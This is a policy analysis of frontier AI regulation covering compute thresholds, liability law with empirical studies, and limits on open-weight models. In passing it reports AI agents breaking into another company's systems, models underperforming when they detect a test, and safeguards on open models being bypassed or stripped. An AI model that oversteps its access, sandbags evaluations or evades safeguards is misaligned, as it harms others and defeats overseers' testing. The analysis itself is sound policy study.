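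The law has less of a gap for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training reinforces the successful ones. SB 53 adds later training to the original run, and the EU also counts cumulative compute. But this compute is hard to measure. Much of it goes to generating attempts that the developer then discards, so nobody can calculate the total from the number of parameters and the size of a dataset. xAI indicated in 2025 that reinforcement learning for Grok 4 took about as much compute as the initial training. An outsider who applied the usual formula to that initial training would have missed about half the total.

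None of the laws counts compute that a model uses after training. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 70-billion-parameter model uses 7 × 10¹³ FLOP to write a 500-token answer. If it first reasons for 50,000 tokens, it uses about 100 times as much and may solve a problem it would otherwise get wrong. Its training compute is 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in both cases. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing thresholds and found that none imposes a duty based on compute used after training.

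*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests that measures of performance should include inference compute, the computation used to run a model. But customers decide how long a model works on a problem, often months after release. A threshold that included their use would lose the main advantage of counting compute, which is that developers know the figure in advance. Still, leaving inference compute out of thresholds is becoming more important. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

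How well a compute threshold serves an advocate's goals depends on which danger they want to prevent. If they fear that the most advanced system will escape human control, they need a rule that covers the leading developers, and a 10²⁶ threshold probably does. The threshold is less suited to preventing a model from helping an amateur make a pathogen, because any model above some fixed level of skill could do so, and developers can reach that level with less compute each year.

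### How many models are above each line

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that it could not confidently place below that level. It estimated that only two models, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, and called its estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative.

| Threshold | Forecast | Number of models |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, end of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
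| 10²⁶ FLOP | Epoch AI, start of 2027 | about 30 (10 to 80 across its scenarios) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Epoch AI, 2030 | 235 (61 to 528) |

These forecasts, from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* and Epoch AI, appeared in 2025. Epoch AI counts only notable models and treats later versions built on the same training run as one model, so a regulator could have to oversee more models than Epoch AI forecasts. A law written for a handful of companies would then cover a large part of the industry, and the officials enforcing it would have to spread their attention across more companies.

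David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, raised this objection in November 2026 to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that the threshold is about a hundredth of what leading models use, so smaller firms would bear costs that big laboratories can easily absorb. Epoch AI's 2025 list offers little support for this, since it consists almost entirely of models from technology giants and well-funded specialists. But the objection gets stronger as computing gets cheaper. The Center for a New American Security expected the price of 10²⁶ operations to fall to about $31 million by 2029, which would put a 10²⁵ run at around $3 million.

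Sacks's comparison is also a reason not to rely on compute at all. If leading models use about 10²⁷ FLOP, that is only about twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, which is nearly two years old. Epoch AI had assumed the largest training runs would grow 4.6-fold a year. The 10²⁷ figure is round and has no stated source, but if it is even roughly right, much of the rapid progress of 2026 came from something other than bigger training runs.

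### Whether developers have stayed under the line

There is little public evidence that any developer has kept a model below a compute threshold to avoid legal duties. AI companies do have an incentive to do so, similar to the one Nvidia had when it designed chips to fit export limits.

Outsiders would also struggle to detect developers keeping their training runs just below a threshold, because outside estimates of compute are too rough. Epoch AI's list includes six models between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, whose developers could have avoided the EU's threshold by trimming their runs slightly but evidently didn't. Most of those models date from before the EU's duties applied, though, and several came from companies with little business in Europe.

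Disagreements over compute figures have been mild. In February 2025 Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. *Boiler Wrecks* puts its training compute just under 10²⁶ FLOP, while Epoch AI's central estimate is about a third of that. No American law attached duties to the 10²⁶ threshold at the time, so Anthropic had no legal reason to understate the model's compute. A similar gap between estimates would matter a great deal in a prosecution under SB 53.

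*Beyond Training* lists four techniques, first described by Pistillo and Villalobos, that could produce frontier capabilities from a training run below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute when the model runs. Developers have good commercial reasons to do all of these anyway. A model can therefore fall below the threshold, and outside the law, even if its developer wasn't trying to evade regulation.

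### Supercomputers in the 1990s

American officials had tried a fixed computing threshold before. During the 1990s they required a licence to export fast computers to countries including China, Russia and India, and measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The limit for military buyers in those countries rose as follows:

| Announcement | Limit without a licence (MTOPS) |
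|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 95-fold in just over six years, doubling about every 11 months. Most of the increases came close together at the end, after the limit had not changed for almost four years while ordinary processors kept improving. Congress had also slowed the process in 1997 by making the president wait 180 days after announcing each increase. In 1999 Apple's new desktop computer was fast enough to need a licence for export to some countries, and the company advertised it as the first personal computer that the government classed as a weapon.

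Even with a higher threshold, a buyer could still link many cheap machines to do the work of one fast one. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, called the system ineffective.

AI thresholds might need to change even more often. If the largest training runs grew 4.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI assumed, a threshold set at a constant fraction of the largest run would have to double every five or six months. The supercomputer limits mostly failed by becoming too strict, but an AI compute threshold can become too strict and too lax at once, because more harmless models exceed it as compute gets cheaper, while better algorithms let dangerous models stay below it.

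### Small models and the first filter

Governor Newsom's main technical objection when he vetoed SB 1047 was that smaller, "specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than those the bill covered. *Boiler Wrecks* gives an extreme example, a model smaller than OpenAI's GPT-3 trained only on material useful for building a nuclear or biological weapon. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or 0.3% of the bill's threshold. That much compute cost about half a million dollars at 2024 prices.

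Nathan Calvin, who advised on the bill, replied that no regulation could reach such models. Their low price supports his claim, since thousands of groups could afford to train one and no agency could monitor them all. But some specialised models come from well-known institutions that publish their work. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. This implies about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, which is well below the EU's threshold but more than 20 times the executive order's threshold for biological models. A lower threshold for models trained on a dangerous kind of data can therefore cover some of the models that concerned Newsom.

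Another reply is that a threshold is only a first filter. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) argued that regulators should use compute to identify models for closer scrutiny, then use tests to determine which of them need safeguards. This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since those models can pass the tests and avoid the safeguards, but it doesn't answer Newsom's objection, because nobody would test a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. The reply works better in Europe, where the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

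SB 53 contains no such power. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the bill's opening findings, which acknowledge that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose serious risks in future, and leave the matter to later legislation.

### Moving the line, testing the model or regulating the company

Legislators can let an agency update the threshold. SB 1047 would have allowed this from 2027 for the compute threshold, but not for the $100 million cost threshold. Since a model had to exceed both, falling compute prices would have exempted more models every year. At a price of $31 million per 10²⁶ operations, a developer could have used about 3.2 × 10²⁶ before the law applied. Under SB 53, the California Department of Technology reviews the definitions annually and sends recommendations to the legislature, which can ignore them. The law firm Orrick's guide,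 *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), notes that nothing guarantees the thresholds will keep pace.

A relative threshold would rise automatically as the largest training runs grew. It might cover every model trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Epoch AI's median projection is that only 11 notable models will meet that threshold in 2030, which officials could manage. But as the threshold rose, it would exempt models more capable than the ones that prompted the law. A single threshold can't both keep the caseload small and catch efficient models, so a legislature has to choose between them.

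Capability tests track what worries advocates more closely than compute thresholds do. An early draft of SB 1047 covered any model likely to perform as well as one above the compute threshold, which could have included a model like DeepSeek's V3. Legislators removed the clause in 2024 after technology companies objected. By December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) had described three serious federal proposals that would have a new regulator evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. California's government has also moved toward testing. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends independent testing throughout training and use, with baseline standards for all AI companies.

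Compute is still useful for first choosing which models to test, provided that officials can add models with strong public test scores. Testing every model would be expensive, and models may perform below their ability when they detect a test. A developer also can't be sure before training whether its model will be capable enough to trigger the duties.

Legislators could instead impose duties on companies. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, with a company's spending on AI research as one possible trigger. The duties would cover everything a large developer does, including small models and systems it never releases. A company could not easily avoid such a law by changing how it trains one model.

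The choice of trigger also matters in SB 53, which reserves its fullest duties for companies with large revenues because legislators wanted to spare startups. The California State Assembly first considered a threshold of $100 million, and the final law set it at $500 million. But a startup can have a lot of money long before it has any revenue. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, which aims to build superhuman AI safely, at $32 billion in 2025, when it had no product. A measure proposed in California in January 2026 would have addressed this by considering a company's valuation, capital or spending together with the capability of its systems, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026).

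SB 53 also applies its revenue test only to developers that pass the compute test, so a wealthy company that trains excellent models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP has no duties under it. A law that covered developers meeting either condition would close that gap. It would also cover some large companies whose models are unremarkable, so it would make sense to start them on light duties, such as reporting what they are training.

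A law can cover the right company and still not require it to report a serious incident, if the reporting duty is too narrow. In August 2026 state legislators held a hearing on the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Mission Local reported that an official from the governor's emergency office told the legislators the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The official was probably referring to the law's definition of an incident, since OpenAI is one of the large developers that SB 53 was written for. While drafting the law, legislators had narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

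## Judging liability rules

Unlike a compute threshold, a liability rule doesn't require legislators to decide in advance which models are dangerous. The evidence on liability is also unusually good, because American states and courts have often changed who pays for harm. Most of it supports the theory that companies take more care when they expect to pay. But some companies arrange their affairs to avoid paying, and no developer could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

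### How the rules divide the cost

American law handles most accidents under a negligence rule. The injured person has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would have prevented. Suppose a $30 million testing programme would have cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. It would have prevented $50 million of expected harm, so a developer that skipped it was negligent by this test.

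Under strict liability, the defendant pays for harm even after taking every reasonable precaution. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and argues for treating frontier AI in much the same way. Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. In many states, though, a plaintiff who claims a design was defective must show that a safer one was available at a reasonable cost, which is close to proving negligence.

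A safe harbour protects a company from some claims if it meets conditions that legislators set in advance. Insurance moves the cost of a claim to an insurer, which then has a reason to check its customer's precautions.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has made the fullest case for relying on liability. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, current American law falls short because victims have to prove negligence and courts can rarely award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. Weil's remedies, as listed in a talk advertised by Harvard College (2026), are strict liability, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous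 capabilities, and punitive damages for risks too large to insure. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see a smaller role for the courts, as a "gap-filler" until regulators take over.

### A firm too small to pay

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm. The expected loss is $100 million, and a developer that had to pay all of it would spend up to that much to remove the risk. But a company can't pay out more than it has:

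expected payment = chance of the accident × the harm or the firm's assets, whichever is smaller

A firm with $1 billion in assets therefore expects to pay only $10 million. The $30 million testing programme would halve the risk, saving society $50 million but the firm only $5 million, so the firm won't buy it.

| Arrangement | What the programme saves the firm | Does the firm buy it? |
|---|---|---|
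| Strict liability, assets of $10 billion | $50 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, assets of $1 billion | $5 million | No |
| The same small firm, with damages tripled to $30 billion | $5 million | No |
| Compulsory $10 billion cover, with a premium that reflects precautions | $50 million | Yes |
| Compulsory $10 billion cover, with the same premium for everyone | Nothing | No |

Punitive damages for the catastrophe itself change nothing, since the firm is already bankrupt. Compulsory insurance works if the insurer can tell a careful developer from a careless one. If it can't, it charges both the same $100 million premium, and the firm has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, because its own assets are no longer at stake.

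Strict liability can also give a small firm less reason to take precautions than negligence does. Suppose the testing programme costs only $8 million. Under strict liability the firm still won't buy it, because doing so saves only $5 million. Under negligence, a firm that buys the programme has taken reasonable care and owes nothing after an accident, so the firm buys it to save the full $10 million. This works only if courts can recognise the programme as reasonable care, which is hard when the technology's own developers disagree about which precautions work.

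The largest AI companies could pay $10 billion in damages, but they couldn't cover the cost of a pandemic. If a company worth $500 billion runs a 0.01% risk of causing $10 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $1 billion. Because the company can pay at most what it is worth, it expects to pay only $50 million, or 5% of the expected harm.

### Charging for the catastrophe in advance

Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which nobody could be compensated. The proposed solution is to charge for that risk earlier, by adding punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals it. Suppose a fault in a model creates $100 million of expected harm that no one could ever collect, and also has a 10% chance of causing a minor accident first:

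punitive damages after the minor accident = $100 million ÷ 0.10 = $1 billion

A developer that leaves the fault in place now expects to pay for the whole risk. But if the minor accident has only a 1% chance, the award has to be $10 billion, which the smaller firm again can't pay.

The court also has to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. AI safety leaders' estimates of the risk of extinction differ enormously, and a judge would hear expert witnesses from both extremes. An appeals court might also reject the award. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the minor accident did $50 million of damage, a $1 billion award would be 20 times the compensation.

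Developers might also prevent the minor accidents without preventing the catastrophe. If they cut the chance of a minor accident from 10% to 1% but don't reduce the larger danger, their expected punitive damages fall by 90%. Advocates would also lose the warnings they hope will move governments to act. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil conceded that this could happen and answered that courts should punish most heavily the kinds of accident whose prevention would also reduce the catastrophic risk. That is the right principle, but it requires courts to know which safety measures reduce that risk, and researchers don't yet agree on that.

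### What happened when liability changed

In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of a pesticide called Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company run by two of its former employees. Kepone dust covered the floor of the plant, and its fumes sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The government fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but by then the company was worth $32, and it never paid.

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, investigated whether this was common. They studied hazards such as industrial carcinogens, where disease may appear decades after exposure and a small company has plenty of time to close. They analysed the entry of small firms into the American economy between 1967 and 1980, and linked the tougher liability rules of the early 1970s to substantial changes in how many small companies entered risky industries. This suggests that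 dangerous work moved to firms with little to lose, although small firms can multiply in an industry for other reasons.

Chemical spills provide a more direct test because researchers can count the injuries. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) compared spill injuries from 1987 to 1995 in states that made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up contaminated sites and states that required proof of negligence. In a simple comparison, states with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as similar states without it. Allowing for fixed differences between states reduced the excess to about 40%. But states with many past spills were more likely to adopt strict liability. When Alberini and Austin modelled that choice, strict liability appeared to halve the number of injuries.

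The reversal in the simple comparison was therefore probably an illusion. The corrected figure is also uncertain, because it depends on predicting each state's choice of law partly from its earlier spills, and a state with bad spills one year tends to have them the next under any law. A rough check within the strict-liability states found a slower improvement of about 10% over five years.

Small manufacturing plants remained a problem in strict-liability states, where 1% more of them was associated with about 1.2% more injuries, while the number of large plants made no difference. In negligence states, injuries rose with the number of large plants instead. Alberini and Austin took this as a sign that large firms were passing risky work to small ones. The abstract of what seems to be a later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* more cautiously suggests that small firms may have specialised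 in riskier processes without necessarily becoming more numerous.

The best of these studies examines a company's protection from its subsidiary's debts. In 1998 the Supreme Court narrowed the circumstances in which a parent company has to pay for an insolvent subsidiary's toxic waste. Some regional courts had already applied a narrow rule, so the decision changed little there. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) uses those regions as a comparison in a study of 6,953 parent companies. Where parents gained protection, their subsidiaries' ground pollution rose by 5–9% over five years. The plants did not produce more, but they made 15–17% fewer of the process changes that reduce pollution. The increase in pollution was concentrated in the subsidiaries least able to pay. This supports the advocates' theory, since companies took less care once they expected to pay less. It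 also shows that the effect of liability depends heavily on whether a court can reach the parent's money.

Currie and MacLeod (2006), in *First Do No Harm?*, used American birth records from 1989 to 2001 to study changes in state medical liability law. Caps on damages for pain and suffering raised caesarean sections by about 5%, which surprised people who expected less liability to mean less unnecessary treatment. The caps also raised preventable complications by 6%, though this estimate was less certain when the study left out some large states. Another reform stopped patients from collecting all their damages from a wealthy defendant who was only slightly to blame. It reduced preventable complications by 13%, apparently because careless doctors could no longer count on someone else to pay. Neither reform measurably affected the babies' condition at birth. Earlier work on elderly heart patients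 had found that limits on liability saved money without harming anyone's health, so these results may not apply to the rest of medicine.

Together, the pollution and childbirth studies suggest that whether a defendant controls the risk matters more than whether it is rich. A parent company can order its subsidiary to install a filter, but a hospital's co-defendant may have no say over the doctor who made the mistake. A rule that makes an AI model's developer pay for a customer's carelessness could weaken the customer's incentive to be careful, as the old malpractice rule seems to have done with doctors.

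Liability can also drive a supplier out of a market. After Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990, its patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer. Other suppliers of materials began to avoid all types of implants. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) found that patenting in implants fell by 36% relative to other medical devices, even excluding the types of implant that had caused the lawsuits. Congress exempted suppliers in 1998, and patenting recovered four or five years later. Two earlier large studies had found that liability increases research on average, partly because companies look for safer designs. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, a separate study by Galasso and Luo of lawsuits against device makers, found fewer new products in the affected categories but no drop in patenting.

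Like DuPont, AI developers sell a general-purpose input to many industries and could leave a risky one at little cost. A safety advocate would welcome it if liability led them to stop offering detailed help with virology. But developers might first stop selling to hospitals, where injured patients can easily sue, and continue to train more dangerous models. That would harm medicine without reducing the risk of catastrophe.

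Frontier training is too expensive to hand to a company with almost no assets, so small firms are less of a problem there. Running the finished model is much cheaper. A developer could let thinly funded startups operate its riskiest agents, and a law that made only the operator liable would encourage this.

### Suits against chatbot makers

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. OpenAI published plans for better safeguards the same day, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The company disputes that ChatGPT caused the death. It says in court papers that the chatbot urged Raine more than 100 times to seek help, according to the law-firm article *Can a Company Be Liable for Wrongful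 Death*.

Many similar claims have followed, and California has grouped some of them into one proceeding in San Francisco. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced three more in October 2026. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reported another suit that month, which blamed ChatGPT for a schedule to reduce a woman's epilepsy medication. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' claims, which ended those cases without a judgment that other courts could follow.

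OpenAI added parental controls within weeks of the Raine suit, so the threat of liability may already have made chatbots safer for teenagers. But newspapers and state attorneys general were pressing the company at the same time, and nobody can say how much the lawsuit contributed. Companies also have a commercial reason to fix this kind of harm, because parents choose which products their children use.

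Cases brought by people who never used the product matter more for catastrophic risk. The heirs of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft after her son killed her and then himself, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025). In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who had killed his mother and himself, according to *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (Daily Journal, 2026). In Florida, a woman is suing OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replied that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (Law360). If courts accept that argument, a developer whose model helped a terrorist would probably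 make it too.

### Bills that add liability and bills that remove it

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove that an AI system caused harm. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because governments were unlikely to agree on it. The EU still has a revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and imposes strict liability. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm when the technology makes this too difficult to prove.

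Victims in Europe therefore lost less from the withdrawal than it might seem, at least if they suffer an injury, property damage or lost data. But businesses can't claim under the revised directive, and a developer can usually avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Nobody yet knows how to detect every way a frontier model might get out of control, so this defence could succeed in the cases that worry advocates most.

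American lawmakers have dropped some AI liability provisions and proposed others. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that California's SB 53 became law only after its sponsors gave up some liability provisions. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a bill to make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. New Jersey's A5607, which was in committee in November 2026, would make chatbot providers liable even if they had taken all reasonable care. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, quotes a consultant who likes the idea because an injured customer mainly wants to know "who is responsible".

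An Illinois bill, SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, would instead protect developers that publish their safety and transparency reports. They could not be sued over the most serious harms, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. For the firm with $1 billion in assets, this would remove an expected payment of $10 million. For a developer able to pay in full, it would remove $100 million, so the bill would weaken incentives most for the companies on which liability works best. Developers would also qualify for this protection by publishing reports, which costs far less than fixing the problems described in them.

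A safe harbour could have stricter conditions. A 2025 Utah law gives makers of mental-health chatbots a defence if they write a safety policy, file it with the state and follow it. A developer must then do some safety work to qualify, though it has no legal reason to do more than the policy contains. Before supporting such a bill, an advocate should compare what a developer would spend to qualify with what it would otherwise have spent to avoid being sued.

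### Insurers are backing away

Weil's plan needs insurers that are willing to cover AI and able to assess its risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion. Some specialist firms sell AI policies, but press reports in 2025 put OpenAI's cover at no more than about $300 million, or 3% of the $10 billion accident.

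Insurers price a risk from past losses, but there are no past AI catastrophes. They also rely on different customers having accidents at different times, but one fault in a popular model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. If legislators required $10 billion of cover and no insurer offered it, the law would work as a ban. Some advocates would welcome that, but legislators would probably reduce the requirement before it shut down an industry.

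Nuclear power offers a partial solution. Each American plant buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor's operator has to contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Operators therefore have a financial reason to care about one another's safety. A similar pool could suit the few companies that train frontier models. But the nuclear law also limits what operators owe, so they don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents, and an AI pool with a limit would have the same problem.

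### Harms that nobody can trace

Chat logs make the current lawsuits possible, because families can read what the chatbot wrote. The New Jersey bill would generally require companies to delete logs after two years to protect privacy. Most injured adults in the state have about two years to sue, but a child's time limit normally starts at 18, and by then the logs could be gone.

The developer of an open-weight model gets no logs from copies that others run themselves. If someone downloads one, removes its safeguards and uses it to design a pathogen, investigators may never learn which model helped. If victims could trace one in ten such disasters to the model used, the small firm's expected payment would fall from $10 million to $1 million. Courts could in theory multiply damages by ten to make up for untraced cases. This works for a $50 million harm, since the firm can pay $500 million, but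 not for a $10 billion one.

Even when victims can identify the model, they may have nobody to sue. Europe's new directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and an American court would struggle to enforce a judgment against a developer in Beijing. Liability is therefore likely to raise costs most for companies that keep their models on their own servers and have assets in the country where the harm occurs. Those companies are also best able to stop misuse, so advocates should be wary of a rule that drives customers away from them.

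### What a company writes down

When a safety researcher warns in an email that a model might help with a bioweapon, the email could be used as evidence in a future trial. Under a negligence rule, proof that the company knew of a danger and released the model anyway can decide the case. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise staff to discuss such risks by phone, or not to run a test whose result could hurt the company in court.

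DuPont's experience shows how much such records can matter. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales used internal documents disclosed in trials over pollution that eventually cost the company around $1 billion. They concluded that polluting had been a rational choice, because DuPont was unlikely enough to be caught. Liability, regulation and reputation all failed to deter it, partly because the company controlled the information. A company that learned from this case might keep fewer records, although the case isn't evidence that companies do so, since DuPont kept its own.

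Strict liability encourages developers to look for faults, an advantage its supporters could emphasise more. A developer that must pay for harm regardless of what it knew gains nothing in court from ignorance, and a test that finds a fault before release saves it money. Ordinary punitive damages restore the incentive to stay ignorant, because they usually depend on showing that the company acted recklessly. Weil's version, which depends on the size of the risk, would avoid this if courts applied it as intended.

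Nobody seems to have measured whether lawsuits have made AI companies test or record less. One sign would be a larger drop in published dangerous-capability results among developers covered by a large verdict than among other developers. Legislators could reduce the danger by requiring certain tests and records, so that a missing record would itself be a violation. They could also bar plaintiffs from using a required test result as proof of negligence if the developer reported it promptly and acted on it. This safe harbour would be narrower than the one in Illinois, and developers would have to look for faults to qualify.

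## Judging restrictions on open-weight models

Liability works only if someone can trace a harm to a company that can pay, and open-weight models often make that impossible. Many AI safety advocates therefore wanted to act before harm occurs, by limiting which weights developers may publish. They expected such limits to keep dangerous capabilities scarce, which was reasonable in 2023, when the best open models came from American and French companies. By the end of 2026 the leading ones were Chinese, and a limit on American developers alone would leave the most capable open model available to everyone.

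### Why advocates wanted limits

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the power to monitor or withdraw it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can often reverse that training easily.

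Some recent Chinese models have weak safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques bypassed the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but testers with less of a stake have found similar results. The Next Web reports in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that the nonprofit SaferAI gave the previous version, GLM-5.2, a series of hazardous hacking and biology tasks, and it refused none of them.

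### The case for releasing weights

AISI also describes the benefits of open weights, and one of its teams depends on open-weight models. Some safety research requires access to a model's internal numbers, which closed developers rarely give to outsiders. A hospital or a bank can run an open model without sending its data to anyone, and no supplier can change or retire the model. When Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide in June 2026 to comply with a government order, people running downloaded models were not affected.

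Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone. Mozilla campaigns for open software and chose examples that support its case. They are still good examples of what a badly drafted law could destroy, but a limit that covered only the most capable models would affect neither.

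Competition is a harder objection to answer. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly 200 American startups warned that a ban on Chinese models would put hundreds of companies out of business and hand the market to Anthropic. The startups have a stake in cheap models, but the price difference is real. AISI put the cost of one long simulated cyberattack at about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

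Low prices help both attackers and defenders. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems, and which side gains more may depend on how fast defenders act. For example, Mozilla publishes security fixes for Firefox before they reach users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 those fixes, and the model worked out how to attack browsers that had not yet received them, for about $1,000 in computing costs. Mozilla could remove much of that particular danger by shortening the delay, without any law about model weights.

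### The instruments

The strictest proposal is to require a licence. In 2023 the American senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that developers of advanced general-purpose models obtain one from an independent body, which could have blocked an open release. Congress never passed the proposal.

Pre-release testing is a milder restriction, because a developer can release the model once it passes. But a test of an open model has to cover what the model could do after other people modify it. Testing only whether it refuses dangerous requests is not enough, because a user can remove the refusals in an afternoon.

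Other rules cover modified copies. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have left the original developer responsible for them unless someone else had spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning (further training). The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give a company that modifies a model the developer's duties if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Stripping out safeguards takes far less than either amount, so both rules would leave the most worrying modifications to the original developer, who can't see them.

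Export rules have mostly avoided published weights. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. It exempted open weights and any closed model less capable than the best open one, so every advance in open models would have narrowed the control. The Trump administration dropped the rule four months later. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". A government has a better chance of stopping a theft of unpublished weights, or of inspecting a company that hosts a large model, than of recalling a file from millions of computers.

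The EU's AI Act regulates open models less strictly than closed ones. A developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free licence doesn't have to prepare most of the technical documentation, though it still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. A model that poses systemic risk loses this exemption. But an open model trained as efficiently as DeepSeek's V3 would fall below the EU's compute threshold for presuming such risk, so it could keep the exemption unless the Commission designated it as a systemic risk.

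### From monitoring to exemption

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on communications policy, recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for now. The NTIA thought there was too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It wanted officials to collect evidence, compare it with warning levels and be ready to act, but it left those levels to be set later.

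The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, did some of the monitoring. It published an assessment of GLM-5.3 within weeks of the model's release and, according to Fasano and colleagues, rated it the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. The administration has nevertheless moved away from restriction. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in August, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that the administration's voluntary testing scheme would leave out open models. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reports in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that the scheme covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and that officials might still review an open model later if its abilities jumped.

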